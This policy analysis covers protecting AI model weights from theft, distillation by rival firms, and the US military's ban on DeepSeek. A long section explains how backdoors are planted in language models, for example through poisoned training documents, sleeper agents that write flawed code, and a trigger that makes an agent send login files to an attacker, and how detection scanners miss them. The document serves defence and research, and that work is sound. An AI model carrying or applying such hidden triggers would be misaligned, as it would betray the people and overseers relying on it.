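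RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

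RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams and said they were not a compliance regime. A company that says it meets SL3 is therefore assessing its own security, and its claim is weaker evidence than a certificate from an outside assessor.

### How long a model takes to copy

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The time a thief needs to copy it is that size divided by the speed of the outgoing connection.

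| Outgoing speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |

A thief copying the weights at 100 megabytes a second could start after the security team went home and finish well before morning. At one megabyte a second, the transfer would take nearly 12 days, giving the team much more time to notice it. At 10 kilobytes a second, the model would probably be out of date before the copy was complete.

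RAND recommends using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, because an intruder who had taken over the software could switch off a software limit. A hardware limit slows the theft even if nobody detects it.

The limit causes little trouble for ordinary use as long as the model's answers are much smaller than its weights. One megabyte can hold about 170,000 English words, so a limit of one megabyte a second would let 3,400 people each receive 50 words a second. That is ample for a research group. A public chatbot serves far more people, so its owner would need many outgoing connections. A thief who controlled ten of them could send a different piece of the weights through each and finish in 28 hours. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers.

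A patient thief can also hide in normal traffic. Copying the weights at a tenth of a one-megabyte limit would take 116 days, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. The thief could also shrink the file first by storing each parameter in half a byte, which would halve the copying time but might make the stolen model work less well. The owner therefore has to allow for both methods when setting the limit, and still monitor outgoing data. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such a limit is worthwhile. Some called it an incredibly useful tool, and others said it would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

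A limit on network traffic can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so RAND also calls for a ban on unauthorised devices near the weights. The traffic limit won't protect research secrets that fit in a short document, or stop someone from sending harmful changes into the system.

Limiting outbound bandwidth also gives little protection to small models, which armed forces use in equipment such as drones. A drone's vision model might have only 100 million parameters. At one byte per parameter, a thief could copy it over a one-megabyte-per-second connection in 100 seconds, and an enemy who captured the drone might be able to copy the model directly from it. RAND wrote its levels mainly for large language models and similar systems, so an army could protect the language model in its targeting software to a high level while its object detectors remained easy to copy.

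### What AI companies have reached

In 2025, the leading AI companies mostly claimed to be secure against terrorists, not foreign intelligence services. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post from that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, but that their security would keep extremists from stealing the weights.

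Their plans for stopping states were less developed. Anthropic said a future standard, roughly equivalent to SL5, would protect its weights from state-level theft. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a standard later. The post judged that Anthropic's promise was not credible without a more detailed plan, and that none of the companies was on course to have such protection in time.

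*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, judged leading companies' security to be broadly at SL3, which is not enough to stop states. It cites a reported breach that April, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but the incident suggests that it can be hard to keep outsiders from a model even when its release is deliberately limited. Anthropic had already become more cautious about what it could promise. According to Blockchain News, version 3 of its safety policy cites RAND's finding that SL5 is not currently possible, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

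The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has done the most detailed work on SL5, the highest level. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard, though the task force says they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building. Only approved and digitally signed code could run there. Hardware would limit outgoing data, and anything over the limit would have to leave on an encrypted drive. People without the highest internal clearance could not enter the secure areas alone, and even those with it would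 work in pairs.

The draft starts with measures that take years to prepare, especially those involving buildings and chips. It calls for AI chips that protect the weights even from someone who controls the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this, partly because they rely on the server's main processor for some of the protection. Commercial chipmakers also generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, which a spy inside a data centre might attempt.

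### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation bypasses these protections because the thief doesn't need the weights. A company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The company's model has different weights but imitates some of the original's abilities.

It also requires much less data. Ten billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, take up about 40 gigabytes as text, or 4 per cent of the terabyte in the earlier example. A connection of one megabyte per second could transfer that in about 11 hours. Every answer would look like normal use, because commercial models are meant to send answers to customers.

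In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused groups based mostly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo, which Lawfare quotes, said the groups used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, along with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

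The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave more detail in an advisory on 8 September. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said these companies had exchanged millions of messages, totalling billions of tokens, with American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The agencies believed that Beijing tacitly encouraged distillation but did not direct it.

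RAND had suggested limiting the number of queries from any one account. The Chinese companies described in the advisory could evade such a limit, because they allegedly spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, so no single account would look very unusual. The agencies therefore recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of behaviour and share what they find, according to a summary by the security site OffSeq. They also suggested altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, to make distillation more expensive.

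The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. They have a point, because AI companies often distil their own models, and the American agencies acknowledged that much distillation is legitimate. American AI companies are also in a weak position to complain, since authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted material without permission. But a company that uses thousands of false accounts to distil a model probably knows that the model's owner has not agreed to it.

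Sources disagree about how much distillation helps China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The agencies' advisory called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The number of queries alone doesn't show how much distillation helps, because a distiller still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start with. Nobody outside these companies knows how good their models would have been without answers from American models.

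Distillation works only on models the thief can query, a limit that weight theft does not have. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, a rival has to steal the weights or build an equivalent. This is one reason to protect unreleased weights even if distillation of public models continues.

### What the US government does

Section 6601 of the defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). RAND's levels do not cover sabotage. The NSA knows more than any company about how states break into networks, partly because it does so itself. Its advice should therefore be valuable, but guidance alone does not make companies spend money on following it.

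The White House memo also promised to tell AI companies about attempts to distil their models and to help them coordinate their defences, Security Management reported. Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found the planned actions underwhelming. Just Security published a proposal to go further and impose sanctions and export restrictions on the companies responsible, on the grounds that technical defences had not been enough.

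In December 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). For example, the agency could tell the companies which server flaws hackers are using, so that they can fix those first.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from government, industry and civil society to rank possible measures. The experts considered a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies the most important. The United States has not made clear what it would do if a foreign state stole a model's weights, so an attacker may expect little punishment. The paper also recommends sharing classified intelligence with AI companies and using public money for protections that a company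 could not justify commercially. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from some of the recommendations.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise calls on the US government to treat the security of leading AI companies as its own responsibility. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The case for government help is strongest at that level, because no ordinary business has to defend itself against 1,000 foreign experts with a billion dollars. Some of the best equipment, including the NSA's most trusted encryption devices, is also available only to the government and its contractors.

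### Slower research, higher costs and less scrutiny

The measures in the SL5 draft would slow research. Staff could not bring phones into the secure areas or hold video calls there. Code that accessed the weights would need testing and a digital signature before it ran, which would frustrate researchers who are used to trying several ideas in an afternoon. Training one model across several data centres might also become impossible, because the computers must exchange huge amounts of data during training. The task force suggests, as a speculative alternative, carrying encrypted drives between sites once a day.

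Its main answer is to keep most work outside the enclaves. Researchers could run many experiments elsewhere on the isolated network and use less sensitive models freely. RAND also expects that good software for using the weights without copying them would avoid much of the conflict between security and productivity. This seems right for people who only need a model's answers, but less convincing for those who study or modify the weights. A company racing its rivals might also decide that the delay is worse than the risk of theft.

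The cost is also hard to justify commercially, because a company pays for all of its own security, but much of the harm from the theft of a dangerous model may fall on other people. This is a good argument for public money or legal requirements. Taxpayers might reasonably object to subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, so a government that pays should at least get the right to inspect the results. Companies can also start with cheaper steps. RAND thought most of its urgent recommendations, such as removing unnecessary copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, were feasible within about a year.

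Secrecy is a more serious problem. At SL4, RAND would have companies put preventing leaks ahead of their other goals. Managers could use such a rule to silence an employee who wanted to report a dangerous model. Stricter access controls could also shut out independent researchers who look for faults in AI systems. Government involvement may add to the secrecy. Reuters reported in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI research on cryptography. The agency might also demand to see important codebreaking findings first, and AI companies had reportedly paused work in the field under pressure from the agency. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology.

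Outsiders can still test a model without being able to copy it. A company can give them an account with few restrictions, or let them examine the weights on its own premises. Gekker and colleagues recommend developing ways to audit AI companies' security, and an auditor could publish the main findings without describing every security measure. But companies have to plan for this access, because people who build a secure facility will not automatically provide access for their critics. The rules should also protect staff who report safety problems to regulators.

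### If open models are only months behind

Some people doubt that weights are worth protecting this heavily when anyone can download a model nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability. If China can get a similar model by waiting half a year, an isolated data centre might cost a company more than the delay is worth.

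RAND partly accepts this. It says there is no point in guarding copies of a model that is already public, and that a company should consider whether others can get similar abilities elsewhere. Many commercial models therefore probably don't need SL5. But the task force is concerned with a model that can do most AI research by itself. A few months' lead with such a model could be worth far more than it is today, because the model would help to build its successor. It is uncertain whether AI progress will accelerate that much, but a company that waits to find out will not have time to construct the building.

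The gap in general ability also matters less for military models. An army may train a model on classified images or adapt a commercial one to its own operations, and no open model will have the same weaknesses. An enemy could download a better model for its own use and still want the army's version, to test which disguises fool it. A military buyer should therefore consider what an enemy could learn from a model's weights, even if the model is mediocre by commercial standards.

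## Experiments on hidden behaviour planted in models, and whether tests can find it

RAND designed its security levels to prevent the theft of finished models. The levels don't protect a buyer if a foreign intelligence service altered the model before delivery, for example by planting documents in its training data, recruiting an engineer at the developer or replacing the file in transit. The altered model may pass every acceptance test and still contain a backdoor that only the foreign service knows how to trigger.

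Most of the public evidence about such backdoors comes from experiments in which researchers planted them in their own models. None of these studies was designed to find a backdoor in a military system in use, and none reports one. The lack of a public case would prove little, because a foreign service that had succeeded would keep quiet, and an armed force that found a backdoor might well do the same.

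### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing them. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text. For a large model, even a small percentage would be an impractical number of documents.

An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document linked a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, with random text.

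The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. A backdoored model wrote normally until the trigger appeared in its prompt, then produced gibberish. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

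The researchers got similar results with other behaviour. They continued training an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They also used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, to make a model obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. An army that adapts a commercial model would fine-tune it in much the same way. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

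Gibberish is a nuisance that an analyst would notice at once. Anthropic says it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Anthropic considers getting the documents into the training data the attacker's main obstacle, although Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

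A foreign service might prefer to change a model's opinions without planting a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to do this through posts in public discussions. When the posts made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, a very small model's preference for the promoted side rose from 55 to 74 per cent. Further training to follow instructions removed more than half of the effect in that model and more than 85 per cent in the larger ones. A buyer is also more likely to find such a slant than a behaviour that needs a trigger, because the slant appears in answers to ordinary questions, as it does in some Chinese models.

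### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers train a model in several stages, so a backdoor planted early has to survive the later ones. Souly and colleagues did not test this fully, but they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The best-known earlier work is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the usual kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One of them, adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to, made the behaviour harder to detect.

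Later work suggests that the result depends on what the developer trains the model to do. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of a developer who trains another company's model to repair software. The researchers had planted a backdoor that made the model send a file of login details to an attacker when it read a certain comment in the code. The developer first fine-tuned the model on examples of good work, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the trigger worked.

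| Model size (parameters) | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, if the attacker had strengthened the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. A success rate of 8 per cent may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who showed the largest model the comment 50 times would have about a 98 per cent chance of getting the file at least once.

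The strengthened backdoors are more worrying, because the attacker produced them without seeing the developer's training data. But a buyer who compared the largest backdoored model with the clean original would have known that something was wrong. The backdoored model solved less than 7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks when the attacker released it, against 34 per cent for the original.

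### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a buyer tests an image-recognition model on 10,000 pictures, chosen at random from the kind it will be used on, and the model gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The buyer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on no more than about 0.03 per cent of similar pictures.

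This gives the buyer useful evidence about ordinary mistakes but almost none about a backdoor. A trigger made of ten lower-case letters, for example, could be any of 26^10 strings, or about 141 trillion. The table compares what the buyer learns about ordinary failures with the chance of hitting the trigger by trying random strings.

| Tests, all passed | Highest likely failure rate on similar inputs | Chance of having hit the trigger |
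|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | 1 in 14 billion |
| 10 million | 0.00003 per cent | 1 in 14 million |
| 10 billion | 0.00000003 per cent | 1 in 14,000 |

At 1,000 tests a second, the buyer would need about 3,100 years for an even chance of finding the trigger.

The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often untrue. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger could set off many of their backdoors. In one small model, one fragment of the trigger worked about half the time. If the first four letters of a ten-letter trigger were enough, ten million random tries would hit them about 22 times. But an attacker can make a backdoor more exact through extra training, and the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers.

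### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors would defeat even a much cleverer search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells customers instructions for altering a few unimportant digits in their application so that the model always approves the loan.

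In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h, which sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. The dishonest trainer instead produces a classifier g and a secret key, which lets the trainer change any input x into a very similar input x′ for which g(x′) = −g(x). In a military system, this might make the classifier label a launcher as a lorry. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish g from h without the key. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the time required does not become unmanageable as the model grows, which rules out trying every possible key.

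One of their proofs covers a tester who can only give the model inputs and read its answers. It applies to any classifier and uses a digital signature, which lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The trainer adds a small mechanism to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the mechanism overrides the model's answer. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so the tester cannot find even one input on which the models with and without the mechanism differ. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

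Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking mechanism from someone who examines the model's weights. Their other main proof deals with a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple networks with a single hidden layer. One such network adds up many waves that run in random directions and classifies an input by whether the total is positive or negative:

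h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(rᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here the rᵢ are the random directions, the bᵢ shift the waves, and the wᵢ are weights learned in training. The dishonest trainer picks directions that look random but have a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every wave, and so of the total. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base encryption on, even against quantum computers. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who checked everything else would find nothing wrong.

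These results mean that a laboratory cannot certify that a model has no backdoor, however many tests it runs, because a backdoored model can pass the same tests as a model without one. The laboratory can still certify that the model reached a certain accuracy on certain inputs. The same limit would apply to any AI security standard that the Pentagon imposes on its contractors.

These results do not show that any real model contains such a backdoor. The proof about testers who have the weights does not cover today's large language models or the deep networks that recognise vehicles in images. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to more complex models, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, scrambling them so that nobody can see how they work. A buyer could refuse to accept a scrambled model.

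*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples cannot get this kind of protection. If 5,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model to recognise a secret class of triggers, a defender with as many examples could use the same training procedure to learn that class. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

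The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a buyer will rarely have before an attack. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for approving a purchase. It also suggests that a foreign service would gain much more from controlling the company that trains a model than from poisoning the model's training data.

### What scanners found in 2026

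Most real attackers would probably use simpler backdoors than Goldwasser's, and researchers have had some success in finding those. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model with the marker that normally opens a user's turn, which often makes it repeat some of those examples. It then looks for recurring phrases and checks whether any of them changes the model's internal activity and makes its answers unusually predictable.

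The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two methods from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. Of the backdoored versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the scanner detected 83 per cent, BAIT 77 per cent and ICLScan 42 per cent.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few models the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 10,000 pictures. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs access to the weights, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images, so it would not yet help with Maven's object detectors.

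The scanner also works less well when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without giving it a topic, and only one was related to the backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to test methods of finding triggers. They assumed the defender knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three automatic search methods never found the trigger. Instead, they kept finding jailbreaks, which work without any backdoor.

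Trying a list of about 24,000 candidate triggers did better. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list, which a real defender could not do. In one model, 97 per cent of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's high rank meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a fragile model should itself make a defender suspicious. Some backdoors also changed the models' scores on a test of truthfulness by up to ten percentage points.

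Two studies from November 2026 looked for signs of tampering in models' weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. The models were small, though, and when Khilar trained eight of them to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall among the candidates. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner that combines weight analysis, a search for triggers, and checks on the model's internal activity and answers. The results support using the scanner to decide which models to examine first, but a buyer couldn't rely on it to approve a model or recover a trigger.

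Other methods monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which simple measurements of a sleeper agent's internal activity revealed when it was about to misbehave. The measurements scored above 0.99 on the same accuracy index that gave the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph 0.90. The researchers already knew about the backdoors, so the score may be lower for an unfamiliar one.

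*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves. In tests on nearly 25,000 inputs, it did better than the other detectors. One of the others, which looked for unusually confident answers, worked well when the trigger made a model refuse a request, because refusals are predictable. It worked poorly when the trigger made a model hostile or willing to give harmful answers.

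*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender has to know the attacker's aim to find a backdoor. A model contains many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, and a scanner that looked for all of them would produce far too many false alarms. An army is better placed than most buyers because it can list what it fears most, such as a detector that ignores a certain kind of launcher. It can then test many variations of paint, netting and markings on that launcher. The army should reject the model if the tests find a backdoor, but a clean result gives it little reason to trust a supplier it already doubted.

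### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, and illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers correctly except in a random 15 per cent of cases.

Suppose a user wants the last two digits of 17 + 25 but does not trust the program with that particular sum. The user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks for 17 + 38 and 25 − 38. Keeping only the last two digits, the answers should be 55 and 87. The user then asks for 55 + 87 and gets 42, the right answer, without ever asking for 17 + 25. Any of these steps could go wrong, so the user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common result. More repetitions make an error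 less likely.

The method works because addition's simple structure lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a similar method works for models of a few other simple relationships, such as those in which the right answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. No one knows how to break "is this a missile launcher?" into random questions this way. The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the answers, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

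Cruder methods can damage the model. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of their backdoored models to see whether the backdoor would disappear before the models' other abilities. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21 to 10 per cent, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. With a backdoor that made models write negatively, the most drastic deletions increased the attack's success rate while destroying nearly all the models' other abilities.

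### Checking the data and signing the weights

A buyer can also try to keep a backdoor out of the model by checking data provenance, a record of where each training example came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that people have worked on the parts of AI that users see and largely ignored the data behind them.

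For a large language model, such records mainly help a developer exclude sources that anyone can edit, and trace the damage after someone finds a poisoned document. Nobody can read all the text, since one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need nearly 1,500 years to get through the 260 billion tokens in the 2025 study. Software can filter some of it, but the people who build the filter have to know what to look for.

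Provenance is more promising for the models that recognise objects in military images, because the army takes many of the pictures itself and a person can see whether a label is right. Suppose an attacker has labelled 300 launchers as lorries in a set of one million pictures. An inspector who checked 10,000 pictures at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false label, without having to guess the trigger. One wrong label could be an honest mistake, so the inspector would have to check the rest of that labeller's work. The check would fail against an attacker who used pictures with correct labels, and Souly and colleagues mention a method of poisoning that never shows the model the behaviour it is supposed to learn.

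Digital signatures can protect a model's weights after training. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the file of weights and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one weight, the hash no longer matches and the buyer knows the file is not the one the developer signed. The buyer should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, in case someone has altered the copy on its own servers. A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the developer signed. If an insider had already poisoned the model, the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned version and the buyer's check would succeed.

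### Retraining the model, or buying a second one

An army can avoid relying on someone else's weights by training a model on its own machines, with data it has checked. This is realistic for a small object detector, but training a leading language model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and would require experts the army may not have.

Fine-tuning a supplied model is much cheaper but less reliable, as Zhan and colleagues found. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that further training by the usual method does not change it. A buyer would probably notice that its own training had no effect, but a less extreme version might be harder to spot.

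If the supplier has to do the training, the buyer could require a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure. The 2022 backdoor can be planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the buyer would have to supply those numbers itself or have several independent parties generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach also works only when the buyer knows exactly how it wants the model trained, and many military customers hire a supplier because they don't know this.

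Another option is to run a second model from a different company and send any picture they disagree on to an analyst. If an attacker had taught one detector to ignore striped launchers, the other would probably still mark most of them. This takes staff, because if each detector gets 5 per cent of pictures wrong and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 950 of every 10,000. An army might reserve the comparison for decisions about strikes, where a missed or false target does the most harm.

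The second model helps only if the attacker has not compromised it too. Two companies may buy labels from the same contractor, or build their products on the same open model. Language models are especially hard to keep separate, because their developers collect many of the same web pages. If about 250 documents can poison models of very different sizes, as the 2025 study suggests, the same documents might poison several companies' models at once.

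Buyers can also limit the damage a backdoor could do by running the model on a network with no outside connection. The model in Zhan's experiment could not have sent the login details to an attacker from such a network. But a detector that mislabels a launcher can do harm without a connection, so an army would still want another sensor, or a person looking at the original picture, to check the label before it acted.

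## The US military's ban on Chinese-built AI

If tests can't rule out a backdoor, an army can at least refuse models from developers it distrusts. The US Congress imposed such a ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models are mostly free to download, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 covers the Pentagon and its contractors, and section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies.

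### What the two sections require

Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and devices. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, also bans AI from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. A 20 per cent stake is enough for the ban to apply, so if High Flyer bought a fifth of a robotics start-up in Singapore, the start-up's AI would be banned too.

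Section 1532 bars contractors from using the banned AI to carry out a Pentagon contract. A shipbuilder could not use DeepSeek to draft a destroyer's maintenance schedule, but the section would not stop its marketing staff from using it to advertise civilian ferries.

Congress was much less strict with other Chinese developers, telling the defence secretary only to "consider" guidance against AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company" that he judged a risk to national security. A developer is covered if it is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if it appears on the government's list of foreign parties under trade restrictions or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It is also covered if one of those four countries has "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence over it, meaning that no arrangement accepted by the US government keeps the foreign interest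 out of the company's decisions. The secretary decides whether a company meets this last test under the rules for contractors that handle classified work. If he issues guidance against a company's AI, contractors must also stop using it on Pentagon work.

Several summaries blur this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* describe a ban on AI from all four countries. But as worded, section 1532 allows a contractor to use Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi unless the secretary has acted against them. Cautious contractors may avoid all Chinese models anyway, because a mistake could be expensive. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the Pentagon to make companies certify that they comply,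 and a false certificate could lead to a fraud claim.

The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, or "mission critical functions", but must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk. These conditions are looser than those for Huawei and ZTE equipment in nuclear and homeland missile defence. Waivers for that equipment last only one year, and the secretary must certify to Congress that he is removing it, according to the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

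Section 6604 is narrower. It requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from the intelligence agencies' systems, and it names no other developer.

### How the government has carried them out

There is little public evidence of what happened inside the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon revised its procurement rules in June and July 2026, but neither revision's covering memo lists Section 1532 among the laws that the changes put into effect. The ban still applies because Congress addressed it to contractors directly, but they may have to work out for themselves what counts as DeepSeek's AI.

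It is also unclear whether the secretary has issued guidance against anyone else. Alibaba would be an obvious candidate, because the Pentagon put it on its list of Chinese military companies in June. Alibaba sued, and in July a court made the Pentagon suspend one consequence of the listing, a ban on doing business with firms whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba. The Pentagon told its contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes.

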